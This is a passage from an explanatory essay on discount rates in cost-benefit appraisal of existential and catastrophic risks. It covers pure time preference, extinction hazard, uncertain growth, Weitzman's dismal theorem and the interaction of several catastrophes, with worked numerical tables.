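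The philosopher John Broome objects that time preference makes the importance of an event depend on who is judging it. Somebody living before Caesar's wars would have had to judge them worse than the World Wars, which killed far more people but were about 2,000 years further away. At ρ = 1%, each death in the World Wars would have counted for about two billionths of a death in Caesar's wars. We find that judgement absurd, and people in Caesar's day could have predicted that we would.

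Mintz-Woo replies that we know the World Wars happened, while the Romans could only have guessed that they would. The Romans were therefore right to give less weight to something that might never happen. This is a good defence of discounting for probability but not of ρ, because a Roman who knew that the World Wars would happen would have had no reason to discount them.

Partiality is a better defence of a positive ρ. Parents care more about their children than about strangers, and some of the philosophers whom Nesje and colleagues surveyed think a society may likewise favour the generations closest to it. One respondent used the Confucian idea of differentiated love to support a positive ρ that declines to zero over a few generations. This doesn't justify a constant rate, because people living in 500 years and in 1,000 years are equally strangers to us. If ρ is 1% for the first century and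 zero afterwards, and h is 0.1%, the future is worth about 390 years of present welfare, compared with 91 if ρ stays at 1% forever.

### Three arguments for a positive ρ

Koopmans argued from the mathematics of infinite sums. In Arrow's simplified version, which Chichilnisky and colleagues quote, humanity lasts forever and lives on goods that perish at once. Only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up adds a small amount to consumption in every later year. With ρ = 0, an endless series of small gains outweighs any finite loss, so the first generation should keep giving up more until it has almost nothing left. Koopmans's own result is more general. Any continuous ranking of endless consumption streams must show some impatience if it always places one stream above another when the first is better at one date and worse at none.

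Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that humanity will not last for ever, because the sun will change and an asteroid or a supervolcano may end it sooner. They therefore weight each generation by the probability that it will exist, which is the product of the yearly chances of survival up to that date. They call this extinction discounting. They prove that the expected total of everyone's welfare is finite if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and a person's utility has both an upper and a lower limit. A planner can then treat all people who come to exist equally without contradiction. If the yearly chance of extinction, h, is 0.1%, Arrow's endless series of gains is worth only 1,000 years of them, so the sacrifice it can justify is limited. Chichilnisky and colleagues also think that Koopmans had a single consumer in mind rather than a society, and they quote him as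 preferring neutrality between generations.

Whether their first condition holds depends on the forecast. If the population grew at 1% a year for ever and h stayed at 0.1%, the expected number of people would be infinite. It would also be infinite if the population stayed constant and h fell towards zero quickly enough. So anyone who believes humanity might one day be permanently out of danger still has to solve Koopmans's problem.

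Arrow also accepted that treating all generations alike was a reasonable ethical demand, but thought it wrong to require any generation to save an extreme share of its income. In the first section's economy with a fixed return on capital, optimal growth is (return − ρ − h)/η once the hazard is included, and the share of income that people must save is growth divided by the return. If the return is 4%, h = 0.1% and η = 1, treating generations alike (ρ = 0) requires people to save 97.5% of their income.

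Raising ρ does too little to reduce saving, since even with ρ = 1.4% they should save 62.5%. Keeping ρ = 0 and raising η to 3 lowers the share to 32.5%. Raising η also addresses the complaint more directly, because the objection is that a poorer generation has to pay for richer ones, and η measures how much that matters. Since η hardly affects the present value of future lives, raising it can limit saving for rich descendants without making their extinction matter much less.

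For extinction, the choice of η does not solve the problem of excessive sacrifice. With ρ = 0, permanently halving the hazard doubles the expected length of the future, so a society should be willing to give up as much as half its welfare every year to achieve it. In the running example, this means living on a quarter of today's consumption, since 7 − 1/0.25 = 3. With ρ = 1% and h = 0.1%, the most it should give up is 4.5% of its welfare, or about 21% of its consumption. People who find the larger sacrifice excessive can raise ρ, or they can keep ρ at zero and openly limit the sacrifice, as Tarsney proposed. Limiting the sacrifice openly seems better, because it does not require claiming that later lives are worth less.

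The remaining argument is that economists should respect the time preference people actually show. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at an average of about 33% a year. Macroeconomists typically use about 5% when they calibrate their models. If these rates were used as ρ, the entire future of humanity would be worth about 3 years of present welfare at 33% and about 20 years at 5%.

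Chichilnisky and colleagues answer that an impatient person chooses between parts of her own life, which tells us nothing about how to weigh her life against somebody else's. They add that market interest rates are set in imperfect capital markets and reflect what people do rather than ethical judgements. One economist in the survey by Nesje and colleagues nevertheless wanted to defer somewhat to individuals' own preferences. That is reasonable when a government decides how to spread a person's income over her lifetime, but much less so when most of the people affected are not yet born and have shown no preferences.

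### What experts choose

The economists' median ρ of 0.5%, mentioned in the first section, comes from a survey that Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) describe in *Discounting disentangled*. They asked for values for evaluating public projects over more than 100 years. The most common answer for ρ was zero, but the mean was 1.1%. These answers did not support the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's statement that there was a broad consensus for a value at or near zero.

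Only 15 of the 29 philosophers in the later survey by Nesje and colleagues gave any numbers, and their median ρ was 0.0% and their mean 0.9%. Among the philosophers who answered the question, 64% chose zero, compared with 25% of the economists. In both groups, a few high answers pulled up the mean.

Philosophers and economists gave nearly the same average discount rate for consumption, but their answers on time preference imply different values for the future that extinction would end. With h = 0.1%, the future is worth 1,000 years using the philosophers' median time preference and 167 using the economists'. The means give 100 and 83 years. An official who wants to follow expert opinion must therefore choose between the median and the mean, which changes the result tenfold for philosophers.

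Taking ρ from these surveys also risks counting extinction twice. In both groups, the most common reason given for a positive ρ was that society may cease to exist, and one economist suggested about 0.2% for catastrophic risk. The 0.5% therefore probably already includes part of h. It is safer to choose ρ on moral grounds and estimate h separately.

### Putting a number on the hazard

The best-known estimate comes from the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. It treated the welfare of all generations equally and discounted welfare only for the possibility that humanity might not exist. Mintz-Woo gives its rate as 0.1% a year, or a chance of extinction of about 10% by 2100. Other writers often list this figure as the review's pure time preference, but in the notation used here it means ρ = 0 and h = 0.1%. (The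 British Treasury also includes an allowance for catastrophe in its official discount rate.)

Most published estimates are probabilities over a century or so. To convert a probability p over T years into a constant yearly hazard, use

h = −ln(1 − p) / T.

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) collects several estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, which over a full century is a hazard of 0.18% a year. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100, or about 0.21% a year. With ρ = 0, these hazards make the future worth about 550 and 475 years, respectively. Dividing the probability p by the number of years T gives a close approximation of the annual hazard when p is small, but a 50% chance over a century requires a hazard of 0.69% a year, not 0.5%.

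The right hazard rate depends on the policy being appraised as well as on the danger. Mintz-Woo arrives at 0.12% by taking Stern's 0.1% and adding 0.01% for the chance that people leave Earth and another 0.01% for the chance that they stay but become immune to the climate, perhaps under domes. Climate policy would stop mattering in either case, so it makes sense to include both chances when appraising it. They would be wrong to include in an appraisal of extinction, because people on other planets would still have lives to lose.

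### When the policy changes the hazard

Mintz-Woo states two conditions for including an event's probability in the discount rate. The policy being appraised must not affect that probability, and the outcome after the event must have the same value whatever the policy was. In an appraisal of a carbon tax, an asteroid that kills everyone meets both conditions. A plague unrelated to the climate that kills part of the population fails the second, because earlier policy affects how many people are there to fall ill. A programme to prevent extinction fails the first, because it is meant to change the probability of extinction.

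The main error in applying a hazard to existential risk is using the same hazard with and without the policy. Suppose ρ = 0 and a programme permanently halves h from 0.1% to 0.05% but reduces welfare by 1% every year. An analyst who follows the Stern Review and discounts welfare at 0.1% in both cases would count the lost welfare but not the lower risk of extinction, and would find a loss of 1% of 1,000 years, or 10 years of welfare. Using each policy's own hazard gives 0.99 × 2,000 = 1,980 years with the programme and 1,000 without it, a gain of 980 years.

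A more careful analyst may add a row for the extra chance of survival in each year, then discount that row at the usual 0.1%. This counts the old hazard twice, once in the survival probabilities and once in the rate. The calculated benefit before costs is then 167 years instead of 1,000.

With positive time preference, the correct gain is far smaller. At ρ = 1%, halving the hazard raises the value of the future from 90.9 to 95.2 years, a gain of 4.3. Choosing ρ = 0 instead of ρ = 1% therefore increases the benefit of this programme more than 200-fold, but increases the present value of a loss 50 years away by a factor of only 1.6.

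A policy usually affects only some dangers. The analyst can keep the hazard from the other dangers in the discount rate and put the rest in an explicit survival probability. If pandemics account for 0.04 percentage points of the 0.1% hazard and a programme halves that share, h falls to 0.08%. This adds 250 expected years to the future at ρ = 0 and 1.7 discounted expected years at ρ = 1%.

### The "Paradox of Doom"

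Growiec and Prettner conclude that, because h acts like a discount rate, people will discount the future more heavily if they come to believe that extinction is more likely. In their view, investments that pay off later, including the prevention of extinction, will then look less attractive, so people will have less incentive to prevent extinction when they think it is more likely.

In the paper's model, humanity goes extinct each year with probability h, and if it survives, each person dies with probability m. The model assumes no time preference. The paper then examines how different decision-makers would discount.

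- A selfish individual discounts at about h + m. It makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else.
- A dynasty, which cares about its members equally, discounts at about h + m − b, where b is the birth rate. If births just replace deaths, only h is left.
- A social planner who adds up the welfare of everyone ever born has a rate that varies at first but settles at the same value as the dynasty's.

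The paper also considers the point of view of a gene. A child carries slightly less than half of a parent's genome, so one birth does not fully make up for one death, and some of the individual death risk, m, remains in the rate. The extinction risk, h, counts in full in every version, because reproduction can insure a family against individual deaths but not against the end of the species.

Suppose m is 1.25%, which implies an average life of 80 years, and the estimated hazard rises from 0.1% to 1%. The selfish individual's rate rises from about 1.35% to 2.25%, while that of the planner with a constant population rises from 0.1% to 1%. A higher estimated risk of extinction therefore raises the discount rate proportionally more for those who care about future generations. The model also gives another reason not to infer ρ from personal impatience, since part of that impatience reflects m,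 which a society that replaces its members should ignore.

The results about discounting are sound, but the conclusion about prevention does not follow from them. The model contains no decision about prevention. Growiec and Prettner infer what happens to prevention from the higher discount rate, as though it were like any other long-term investment. This treats h as fixed, even though the purpose of prevention is to change h. They acknowledge an exception for interventions that people believe would lower the risk. That exception covers nearly all prevention, because a programme that nobody expects to reduce the risk would not be worth funding at any discount rate.

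A narrower version of the paradox still holds. Preventing extinction this year preserves a future worth 1/(ρ + h), which is smaller when other dangers remain. How those dangers affect the value of prevention depends on how the programme changes the hazard. The following table compares the gains, in years of present welfare, from a single action that lowers the one-time probability p by one percentage point and from a programme that halves h permanently.

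| Hazard h | Lowering p by one point once, ρ = 1% | Halving h for ever, ρ = 1% | Halving h for ever, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 4.3 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.67 | 13.3 | 200 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 16.7 | 100 |
| 1.4% | 0.42 | 17.2 | 71 |
| 2% | 0.33 | 16.7 | 50 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 11.9 | 20 |

The gain from the single action falls steadily as h rises, as the paradox predicts. At ρ = 1%, however, the gain from halving the hazard quadruples between h = 0.1% and h = 1.4% before it declines. In general, this gain is

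1/(ρ + h/2) − 1/(ρ + h) = h / [(2ρ + h)(ρ + h)],

which is largest when h = √2 ρ, or about 1.4ρ. A higher hazard leaves more danger to remove but a shorter future to save. While h is well below ρ, time preference has already shortened the future that matters, so extra danger shortens it only a little further and the first effect is stronger. With ρ = 0 there is no such range, and the gain from halving h is simply 1/h.

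Which danger has grown also matters. Suppose pandemics contribute a hazard of 0.05% and all other dangers together another 0.05%, and new evidence then raises the figure for pandemics to 0.5%. At ρ = 1%, the value of halving the pandemic hazard rises from 2.1 to 12.4 years, while the value of halving the other dangers falls from 2.1 to 1.1 years. At this rate, recognising that one risk is larger strengthens the case for reducing it but weakens the case for reducing the others. At ρ = 0 both gains fall, to 152 years for pandemics and 9 years for the other dangers.

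### High constant risk over many centuries

Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion to Growiec and Prettner with a different argument. In his models, the belief that extinction is very likely undermines the belief that preventing it is astronomically more important than any other goal. He addresses people who hold both beliefs, most of whom think that the first supports the second.

The basic model comes from Ord, has no time preference and divides time into centuries. If every century has the same value and the same extinction probability p, the expected future is worth (1 − p)/p centuries. This is 4 centuries at p = 20% and 999 at p = 0.1%. Lowering the risk then has the following value, in multiples of the value of the present century.

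| What the action does | p = 20% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of this century's risk | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Removes one percentage point of this century's risk | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Removes a tenth of the risk in every century | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| Removes a tenth of this century's risk, when the Nth century is worth N times the present one | 0.5 | 5 |

In the first row, a higher risk doesn't change the action's value, because the action removes more risk but saves a future that is shorter by the same factor. In the other rows, a higher risk makes the action less valuable. If every century has the same value, eliminating all risk for one century is worth no more than one extra century.

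The result agrees with the formula for halving h when ρ = 0, because the gain from halving h then also falls as h rises. If ρ is positive, the gain can rise with h. A risk of 20% a century is a yearly hazard of 0.22%. For anyone whose ρ is above about 0.16%, permanently halving that hazard would be worth more if the hazard were somewhat higher. But a higher ρ also reduces the value of every reduction in risk. With h = 0.22%, halving the hazard adds about 450 years at ρ = 0 and about 25 at ρ = 0.5%.

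Thorstad's figures, such as 0.56 of a century, are modest, as he describes them, only compared with the astronomical claims he is attacking. An action worth that much is worth 56 years of the welfare of everyone alive, far more than any ordinary public project could achieve. His argument is stronger for very small reductions in risk. A one-in-a-trillion cut in this century's risk is worth a trillionth of a century, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

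### Hazards that are uncertain or likely to fall

All these results assume a constant hazard, which is hard to justify for extinction. In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper, Wei Dai asks what danger could plausibly stay at 10% a century forever. He argues that a technologically mature civilisation could build defences against every known threat and would no longer be surprised by new inventions. He puts the chance that some threat has no practical defence at perhaps 20%.

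Even if the hazard is constant, nobody knows what it is, and using the average of the possible values understates the expected value of the future. Suppose h is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. With ρ = 0, the future is worth 100 years in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so its expected value is 5,050 years. Using the average hazard of 0.505% would give only 198 years.

Applying the average of the two hazards to every year is wrong because survival is evidence that the hazard is low. Humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 years if the annual hazard h were 1%, and a 95% chance if it were 0.01%. People alive then could be almost certain that they faced the lower hazard, and their expected hazard would be about 0.017%. The rate that an analyst should apply to each later year therefore declines, even though the hazard in each case is constant.

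*The discount rate is not zero* makes this mistake after a more careful start. It lets the hazard fall over the next two centuries, then holds it at 1 in 10,000 a year forever, which it describes as an average of unknowable fluctuations. The result is an expected future of 8,200 years. A commenter objects that this estimate would hold only if one were more than 99% sure that humanity will never reach a stable, safe state. The commenter cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods because futures with high rates soon add almost nothing to the average.

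Thorstad does analyse a falling risk, which he calls the time of perils hypothesis. Let p be 20% for this century and the next, and 0.1% afterwards. By his formula, the expected future is then worth 641 centuries instead of 4, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries instead of 0.1. He accepts that this would restore the astronomical value of prevention, but he finds the arguments for it weak. Settling other planets, for instance, would do little against engineered diseases or hostile AI. (Another argument, that richer societies will spend more on safety, depends on how growth affects the hazard.)

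Doubts about the hypothesis do not justify assuming a constant risk instead. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the risk will fall in this way, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% a century. The expected future is still worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 641 = 68 centuries, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as under the constant risk. A critic may fairly object that almost all of this value comes from an unlikely scenario with a very long future. The disagreement is then about how much weight to give such scenarios, and using a single averaged hazard would hide that disagreement.

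It is better to give each scenario its own survival probabilities, calculate the policy's effect in each, and average the results. The choice of method matters less when ρ is higher. In the example with hazards of 1% and 0.01%, averaging the hazards first gives 198 years at ρ = 0 and 66 years at ρ = 1%, while averaging the results gives 5,050 and 75 years.

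## Adjust for uncertain growth and very large losses

When people survive a catastrophe, the growth term ηg stays in the calculation of what they lose. It needs correcting, however, because the Ramsey rule assumes that growth is known and that the loss is small. (The extinction hazard h is zero in the examples that follow, to keep these corrections visible.)

### The precautionary term

Suppose a project pays a certain amount at date t, but nobody knows how rich people will be by then. The present value of one unit is then an average over the possible levels of consumption,

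R(t) = e^(−ρt) E[(c_t / c_0)^(−η)],

where E means the average weighted by probability. With η = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and a quarter as much to people whose consumption has doubled. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is 2.125, so the dollar is worth more than twice as much as it would be if consumption were sure to stay the same. Bad outcomes raise the value of a dollar by more than good outcomes lower it, which is a reason to put more aside for an uncertain future. Economists call this attitude prudence.

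Gollier turns the average into a rate by making some standard assumptions. The payoff is small and certain, η is the same at every level of consumption, and the yearly change in log consumption follows a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation σ. Each year's change is also independent of the others. The log of c_t / c_0 then has mean gt and variance σ²t, and the average gives

r = ρ + ηg − ½η²σ².

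This is the extended Ramsey rule, and its last part is the precautionary term. Over the past century, Western economies grew at about 2% a year per person with a standard deviation of about 3%. With ρ = 0 and η = 2, the precautionary term is 0.18 percentage points, so ordinary booms and recessions lower the discount rate only from 4% to 3.82%.

### Why the long-run rate falls

Independent good and bad years largely offset each other over a century. A mistake about the growth rate itself keeps accumulating. Take η = 2 and ρ = 0, and suppose that growth will be either 0% for ever or 4% for ever, with equal odds. Average growth is 2%, which gives a Ramsey rate of 4%. But the present value of a certain dollar is

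½ × 1 + ½ × e^(−0.08t),

and after 100 years this is 50 cents, which corresponds to a rate of only 0.7%. The next table (our arithmetic, like the example) compares this case with one in which growth is 0% or 4% by a fresh coin toss every year.

| Years ahead | Value of $1, one toss for all time | Discount rate | Value of $1, a new toss every year | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.96 | 3.9% | $0.96 | 3.9% |
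| 10 | $0.72 | 3.2% | $0.68 | 3.9% |
| 50 | $0.51 | 1.4% | $0.14 | 3.9% |
| 100 | $0.50 | 0.7% | $0.02 | 3.9% |
| 200 | $0.50 | 0.3% | $0.0004 | 3.9% |

If growth is 4% for a century, people end up with 55 times today's consumption, and a dollar then is worth a three-thousandth of a dollar now. If growth is zero, a dollar keeps its full value, so almost all of the 50 cents comes from the zero-growth case. An uncertain extinction hazard lowers the long-run rate for the same mathematical reason. Forecasting only average consumption would hide the effect of the zero-growth case, because the average in a hundred years is 28 times today's consumption, which seems to justify a very high rate.

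*Planetary boundaries of consumption growth* (Gluzberg and Katz, 2018) derives the discount rate for almost any random pattern of growth. The rate is the same at every horizon if shocks to growth are independent, but declines with the horizon if they persist. The rate may also decline because finite natural resources may limit consumption. For example, suppose η = 2, ρ = 0 and growth would be 2% without a limit. If consumption can never exceed ten times today's level, the paper's formula gives a rate of about 3% for a payment in 100 years and 1.5% for one in 300 years.

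Gollier also considers the case where beliefs about long-run growth follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is s, the precautionary term becomes ½η²(σ² + s²t), which grows linearly with time t. With η = 2, average growth of 2%, σ = 3% and s = 1%, the discount rate is 1.8% at 100 years and turns negative after about 190 years. He then uses work by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, who combined the forecasts of 13 experts and found average growth of 2.1% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1%. Gollier reports a 90-year rate of 2.4%, although these inputs give about 2.0% in his formula. Both figures are far below the 4.2% given by the simple rule. Some governments base their declining official rates on this kind of argument.

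Uncertain growth has much less effect on the value of lives than on the value of money, because the growth term has already cancelled. In the coin-toss example, uncertainty makes a dollar in 100 years worth 27 times as much as it would be with certain growth of 2%. With the running example's utility function, it lowers the value of a life-year at that date from 6.9 to 6.5 years of today's consumption.

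### Safeguards that pay off in bad times

The payments so far have been the same in every future. The payoffs of real projects depend on how the economy does, and a safeguard often pays most when people are poor. Gollier sets η = 2 and ρ = 0 and compares projects that each have an expected payoff of $1,000 in a hundred years. In his example, there is a 90% chance that consumption grows by 2.33% a year forever and a 10% chance that it shrinks by 1% a year forever.

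| Project | Payoff if the economy grows | Payoff if it shrinks | Present value | Discount rate on the expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain payment | $1,000 | $1,000 | $747 | 0.29% |
| Safeguard | $500 | $5,500 | $4,068 | −1.40% |
| Ordinary investment | $1,100 | $100 | $83 | 2.49% |

The safeguard is worth 49 times as much as the ordinary investment, though their expected payoffs are identical. A dollar in the shrinking economy is worth $7.39 today, and one in the growing economy is worth less than a cent.

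Economists measure this pattern with the consumption beta, β, the percentage by which a project's benefit is higher when consumption turns out 1% higher. Under the assumptions of the extended Ramsey rule, a project's discount rate is

r + βπ, with π = ησ²,

where r is the rate for a certain payment and π is the risk premium. A safeguard with a negative beta gets a lower rate because it works as insurance. Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng estimated betas from American data for 1997 to 2018 and got 2.27 for railways and −0.32 for hospitals. With the 90-year rate of 2.4% and a premium of 1.8%, Gollier would discount the benefits of railways at 6.5% and those of hospitals at 1.8%.

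With ordinary fluctuations alone, π is only 0.18%, and beta would hardly matter. The economist Robert Barro got much larger effects by adding rare disasters. In Gollier's version, consumption follows its normal pattern in 99% of years and halves in the other 1%. The rate for a certain payment falls from 3.82% to 0.71%, while the rate for a project with a beta of 1 falls from 4% to 2.45%. (Gollier gives 2.45% as the premium itself, but in his formula it is the whole rate, which leaves a premium of about 1.7 percentage points.)

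A safeguard with a beta of −1 provides twice the benefit when consumption halves. Gollier's formula gives it a discount rate of 3.6% without disasters, but including a small annual chance of disaster lowers the rate to −2.5%. An expected benefit of $1 million in a hundred years has a present value of about $26,000 at the first rate and $12 million at the second.

How much to trust this depends on whether a 1% annual chance of losing half of consumption is realistic. Barro's disasters help explain why safe assets have earned only around 1% a year after inflation and shares much more, which the model without disasters cannot explain. But matching market returns is only indirect evidence about events that may not have happened yet. Past experience is inconclusive too, because even if the 1% is right, there is a 37% chance of a century without such a disaster.

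A project that prevents harm can have a positive or a negative beta. Gollier explains that cutting carbon emissions works as insurance if the main uncertainty is how badly the climate responds, because the futures with the most damage are also the poorest. If the main uncertainty is productivity, the richest futures produce the most emissions and damage, so cuts bring the largest benefits when people are rich. Dietz, Gollier and Kessler simulated a standard climate model and found a beta close to 1, largely because damage in the model is proportional to income. The same question arises for any danger that grows with the economy.

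### Compute a large loss as a fall in welfare

Beta adjusts the rate for small projects, such as adding a little to a food reserve. Preventing the collapse itself is a large project, because it changes the marginal utility that the rate is supposed to measure. If a disaster destroys a share x of consumption at date t, its present value is

e^(−ρt) [u(c_t) − u((1 − x)c_t)] / u′(c_0).

In the running example (η = 2, ρ = 0 and growth of 2%), consumption in year 50 is 2.72 times today's. Halving it reduces utility by 1/1.36 − 1/2.72 = 0.37, so the loss is worth 0.37 years of today's consumption. The marginal formula discounts the lost consumption, 1.36, at 4% and gives 0.18, half the correct amount. If consumption today is $40,000 per person a year, the correct value is about $14,700 per person, and the marginal formula gives about $7,400.

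| Share of consumption lost in year 50 | Marginal formula | Difference in welfare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0037 | 0.0037 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.037 | 0.041 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 1.10 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 3.31 | 10 |

With η = 2, the ratio is 1/(1 − x) at any date. An analyst can ignore it for a loss of a few per cent, but for a collapse of 90% the marginal formula is wrong by a factor of ten. The formula would never give more than 0.37 years, even if people lost everything.

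An analyst can still use the spreadsheet with its 4% discount rate, but should enter a halving of consumption in year 50 as a loss of 2.72, a full year's consumption at that date, even though people lose only half of that. The fall in utility equals 2.72 units at their original marginal value. Most collapses last longer than a year, so each year needs its own entry. If consumption stays at half its previous path forever after year 50, the total loss is 18.4 years of today's consumption, compared with 9.2 by the marginal formula.

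Growth still reduces these losses. Halving consumption for a year would cause a loss equal to 1 year of today's consumption if it happened now, but only 0.37 years if it happened in year 50, when the survivors would still be 36% richer than people are now. The size of this reduction depends on η. At η = 1 there is none, because halving consumption reduces utility by the same amount at every income.

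In this example, a loss of about 95% reduces consumption in year 50 to a seventh of today's average, where utility is zero. The welfare loss is then equivalent to 6.6 years of today's consumption, the same as if everyone had lost that year of life. For larger losses, the function would make survival worse than death, and the appraisal depends on utility at consumption levels close to zero.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

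Weitzman's "dismal theorem", from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), shows that under some conditions the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, however unlikely the catastrophe is.

Scientists have to estimate the probability of extreme outcomes that nobody has ever observed, so they cannot use data to rule out that very bad outcomes are more likely than they seem. When analysts include this uncertainty in their forecast, probabilities tend to fall slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman calls a distribution fat-tailed if its probabilities approach zero more slowly than exponentially.

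His example is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of greenhouse gases. He averaged 22 published studies and took the chance of more than 10°C to be about 1%. After allowing for gases released by thawing soils and similar feedbacks, he raised that estimate to about 5%, with a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He describes these figures as wildly uncertain and "unbelievably crude".

Marginal utility, c^(−η), rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With η = 2, every further halving of consumption makes a dollar four times as valuable and roughly doubles the loss of utility. The expected loss therefore depends on whether the probability of worse outcomes falls faster than the loss of utility rises. If the tail is fat, the probability of each further halving eventually becomes almost as high as that of the one before, so the loss rises faster than the probability falls.

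This illustration (our arithmetic) starts from today's consumption of $40,000. In the thin-tailed case, consumption has a 1% chance of halving once, and each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before. In the fat-tailed case, the probability of k halvings is 1% divided by k². The table shows how much each outcome adds to the expected loss, in years of today's consumption.

| Number of halvings | Yearly consumption left | Contribution, thin tail | Contribution, fat tail |
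|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | $10,000 | 0.003 | 0.0075 |
| 5 | $1,250 | 0.00003 | 0.012 |
| 10 | $39 | 0.00000001 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 4 cents | almost nothing | 26 |

The contributions shrink in the thin-tailed case and total 0.014, but in the fat-tailed case they eventually grow without limit, so the total is infinite. The expected marginal utility of a dollar is then infinite too, and because the discount rate is derived from it, no finite rate exists. Society would seem obliged to give up almost everything to add a little to future consumption. Pure time preference cannot prevent this, because infinity times any positive discount factor is still infinite.

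### Nordhaus's reply and a limit on the loss

William Nordhaus, the economist who developed one of the main climate models, objected to the theorem's scope. Nordhaus (2010) agrees that standard cost-benefit analysis would fail if the expected loss were unlimited, but says that this happens only "under limited conditions" on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. The illustration meets both conditions. Its expected loss would be finite if the tail thinned fast enough or if the utility function put a limit on losses.

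A limit on losses seems reasonable, because the infinite total comes from outcomes such as living on four cents a year. Nobody could survive on that, and every appraisal that uses the value of a statistical life puts a finite price on death. Weitzman imposed such a limit to get a usable answer. He based it on something like the value of a statistical life, applied to the end of civilisation or of the natural world as people know it, and presumed it was very large.

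The limit solves the mathematical problem but leaves a practical one. The next table shows the total expected loss in the same two cases, for different limits on the loss from a disaster. All amounts are in years of today's consumption.

| Largest possible loss | Expected loss, thin tail | Expected loss, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 60 | 0.014 | 0.16 |
| 600 | 0.014 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0.014 | Infinite |

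A limit of 6 treats the worst outcome as the loss of one year of life for everyone. Higher limits are appropriate if the disaster would also take away later years or prevent future generations from existing. The choice of limit makes no difference with a thin tail, but raising it a hundredfold with a fat tail makes the expected loss 20 times as large. Weitzman concluded that such a limit could matter more than the discount rate, and the example supports him even though its expected loss is finite.

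Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, responded to Nordhaus's objections. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the formal apparatus. The basic ideas are easier to defend, because an official cannot act on an infinite loss. The same reasoning would require unlimited spending on every danger with a fat tail. But the official can test whether a recommendation changes when the worst outcomes are assumed to be more likely or more damaging. If it does, the report to ministers should give the assumed limit on losses as prominently as the discount rate.

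### Several catastrophes at once

A correct calculation for one catastrophe may still lead to the wrong decision when there are others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government should sometimes not prevent a disaster even when preventing it, considered alone, is worth more than it costs.

In their simplest case, two disasters are certain to strike at a future date unless people prevent them. Each one halves consumption, so both together leave a quarter. There is no growth or time preference, and η = 2. Preventing either disaster costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the later date. People would give up as much as 40% to prevent one of them while the other goes ahead, so each project passes the usual test. Adding up the utility −1/c for the two dates gives

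- −5 if they prevent neither disaster,
- −4.62 if they prevent one,
- −4.73 if they prevent both.

They should therefore prevent one and accept the other. Paying for the first project leaves people with less, so giving up another 35% hurts more. Preventing the first disaster also makes them richer later than they would otherwise be, which reduces the value of preventing the second. After paying for the first project, they would give up at most a third of what remains to prevent the second disaster, which is less than the 35% it costs.

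Choosing the most valuable project first and working down the list can also lead to the wrong set of projects. Martin and Pindyck describe three disasters, again with η = 2. Preventing the first costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Preventing either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If the government could prevent only one, it should choose the first. Preventing all three would be better than that, but preventing only the two smaller ones is best.

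Many small projects together can cause the same problem. Suppose society faces many separate dangers, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. It should prevent only 17 of them if η = 2, and only six if η = 4. If η = 1, the problem disappears and the government can judge each project on its own. At η = 2, a single programme that costs 0.1% of consumption raises marginal utility by only about 0.2%, so an agency can also appraise it separately, provided that the government isn't funding hundreds like it.

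In their two-disaster case, people would pay 33% to prevent one disaster if it were the only one, and 40% if the other existed too. With η above 1, a second danger that people survive makes prevention more valuable, because it leaves them poorer and each remaining dollar matters more. They find that a second danger that would cause extinction instead makes any single act of prevention less valuable, because it shortens the future that the act preserves. A single adjustment for "other risks" would therefore go in the wrong direction for one of these two kinds of danger.

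Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven dangers, with growth and time preference both at 2%. At η = 2, the government should prevent five of them, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. At η = 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The climate catastrophe is rare but severe in their figures, so a higher η gives it more weight. They call the inputs speculative, so the difference between the two lists is more informative than either list. It shows that the ranking of catastrophes can depend on η even when everyone agrees on the probabilities and costs.

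### Catastrophes that kill people

Some disasters kill people but leave the survivors' incomes almost unchanged. The 1918 influenza killed around 5% of the population of Europe and the United States and had little effect on output. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) converts such deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption, so that governments can compare pandemics with economic collapses.

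They set the value of a statistical life at s times lifetime consumption, with s = 7 as a typical estimate. A death is then as bad as cutting a person's consumption to the fraction

[1 + s(η − 1)]^(1/(1−η)).

At η = 2 this is one-eighth, a fall of about 88%. A disaster that kills 5% of the population is as bad as one that reduces everyone's consumption by 26%. The running example gives a similar figure for today, 23%, because a v of 6 is close to an s of 7. Martin and Pindyck conclude that people should be willing to give up more than 10% of consumption every year to eliminate future pandemics. They attribute part of this willingness to the separate risk of economic disasters.

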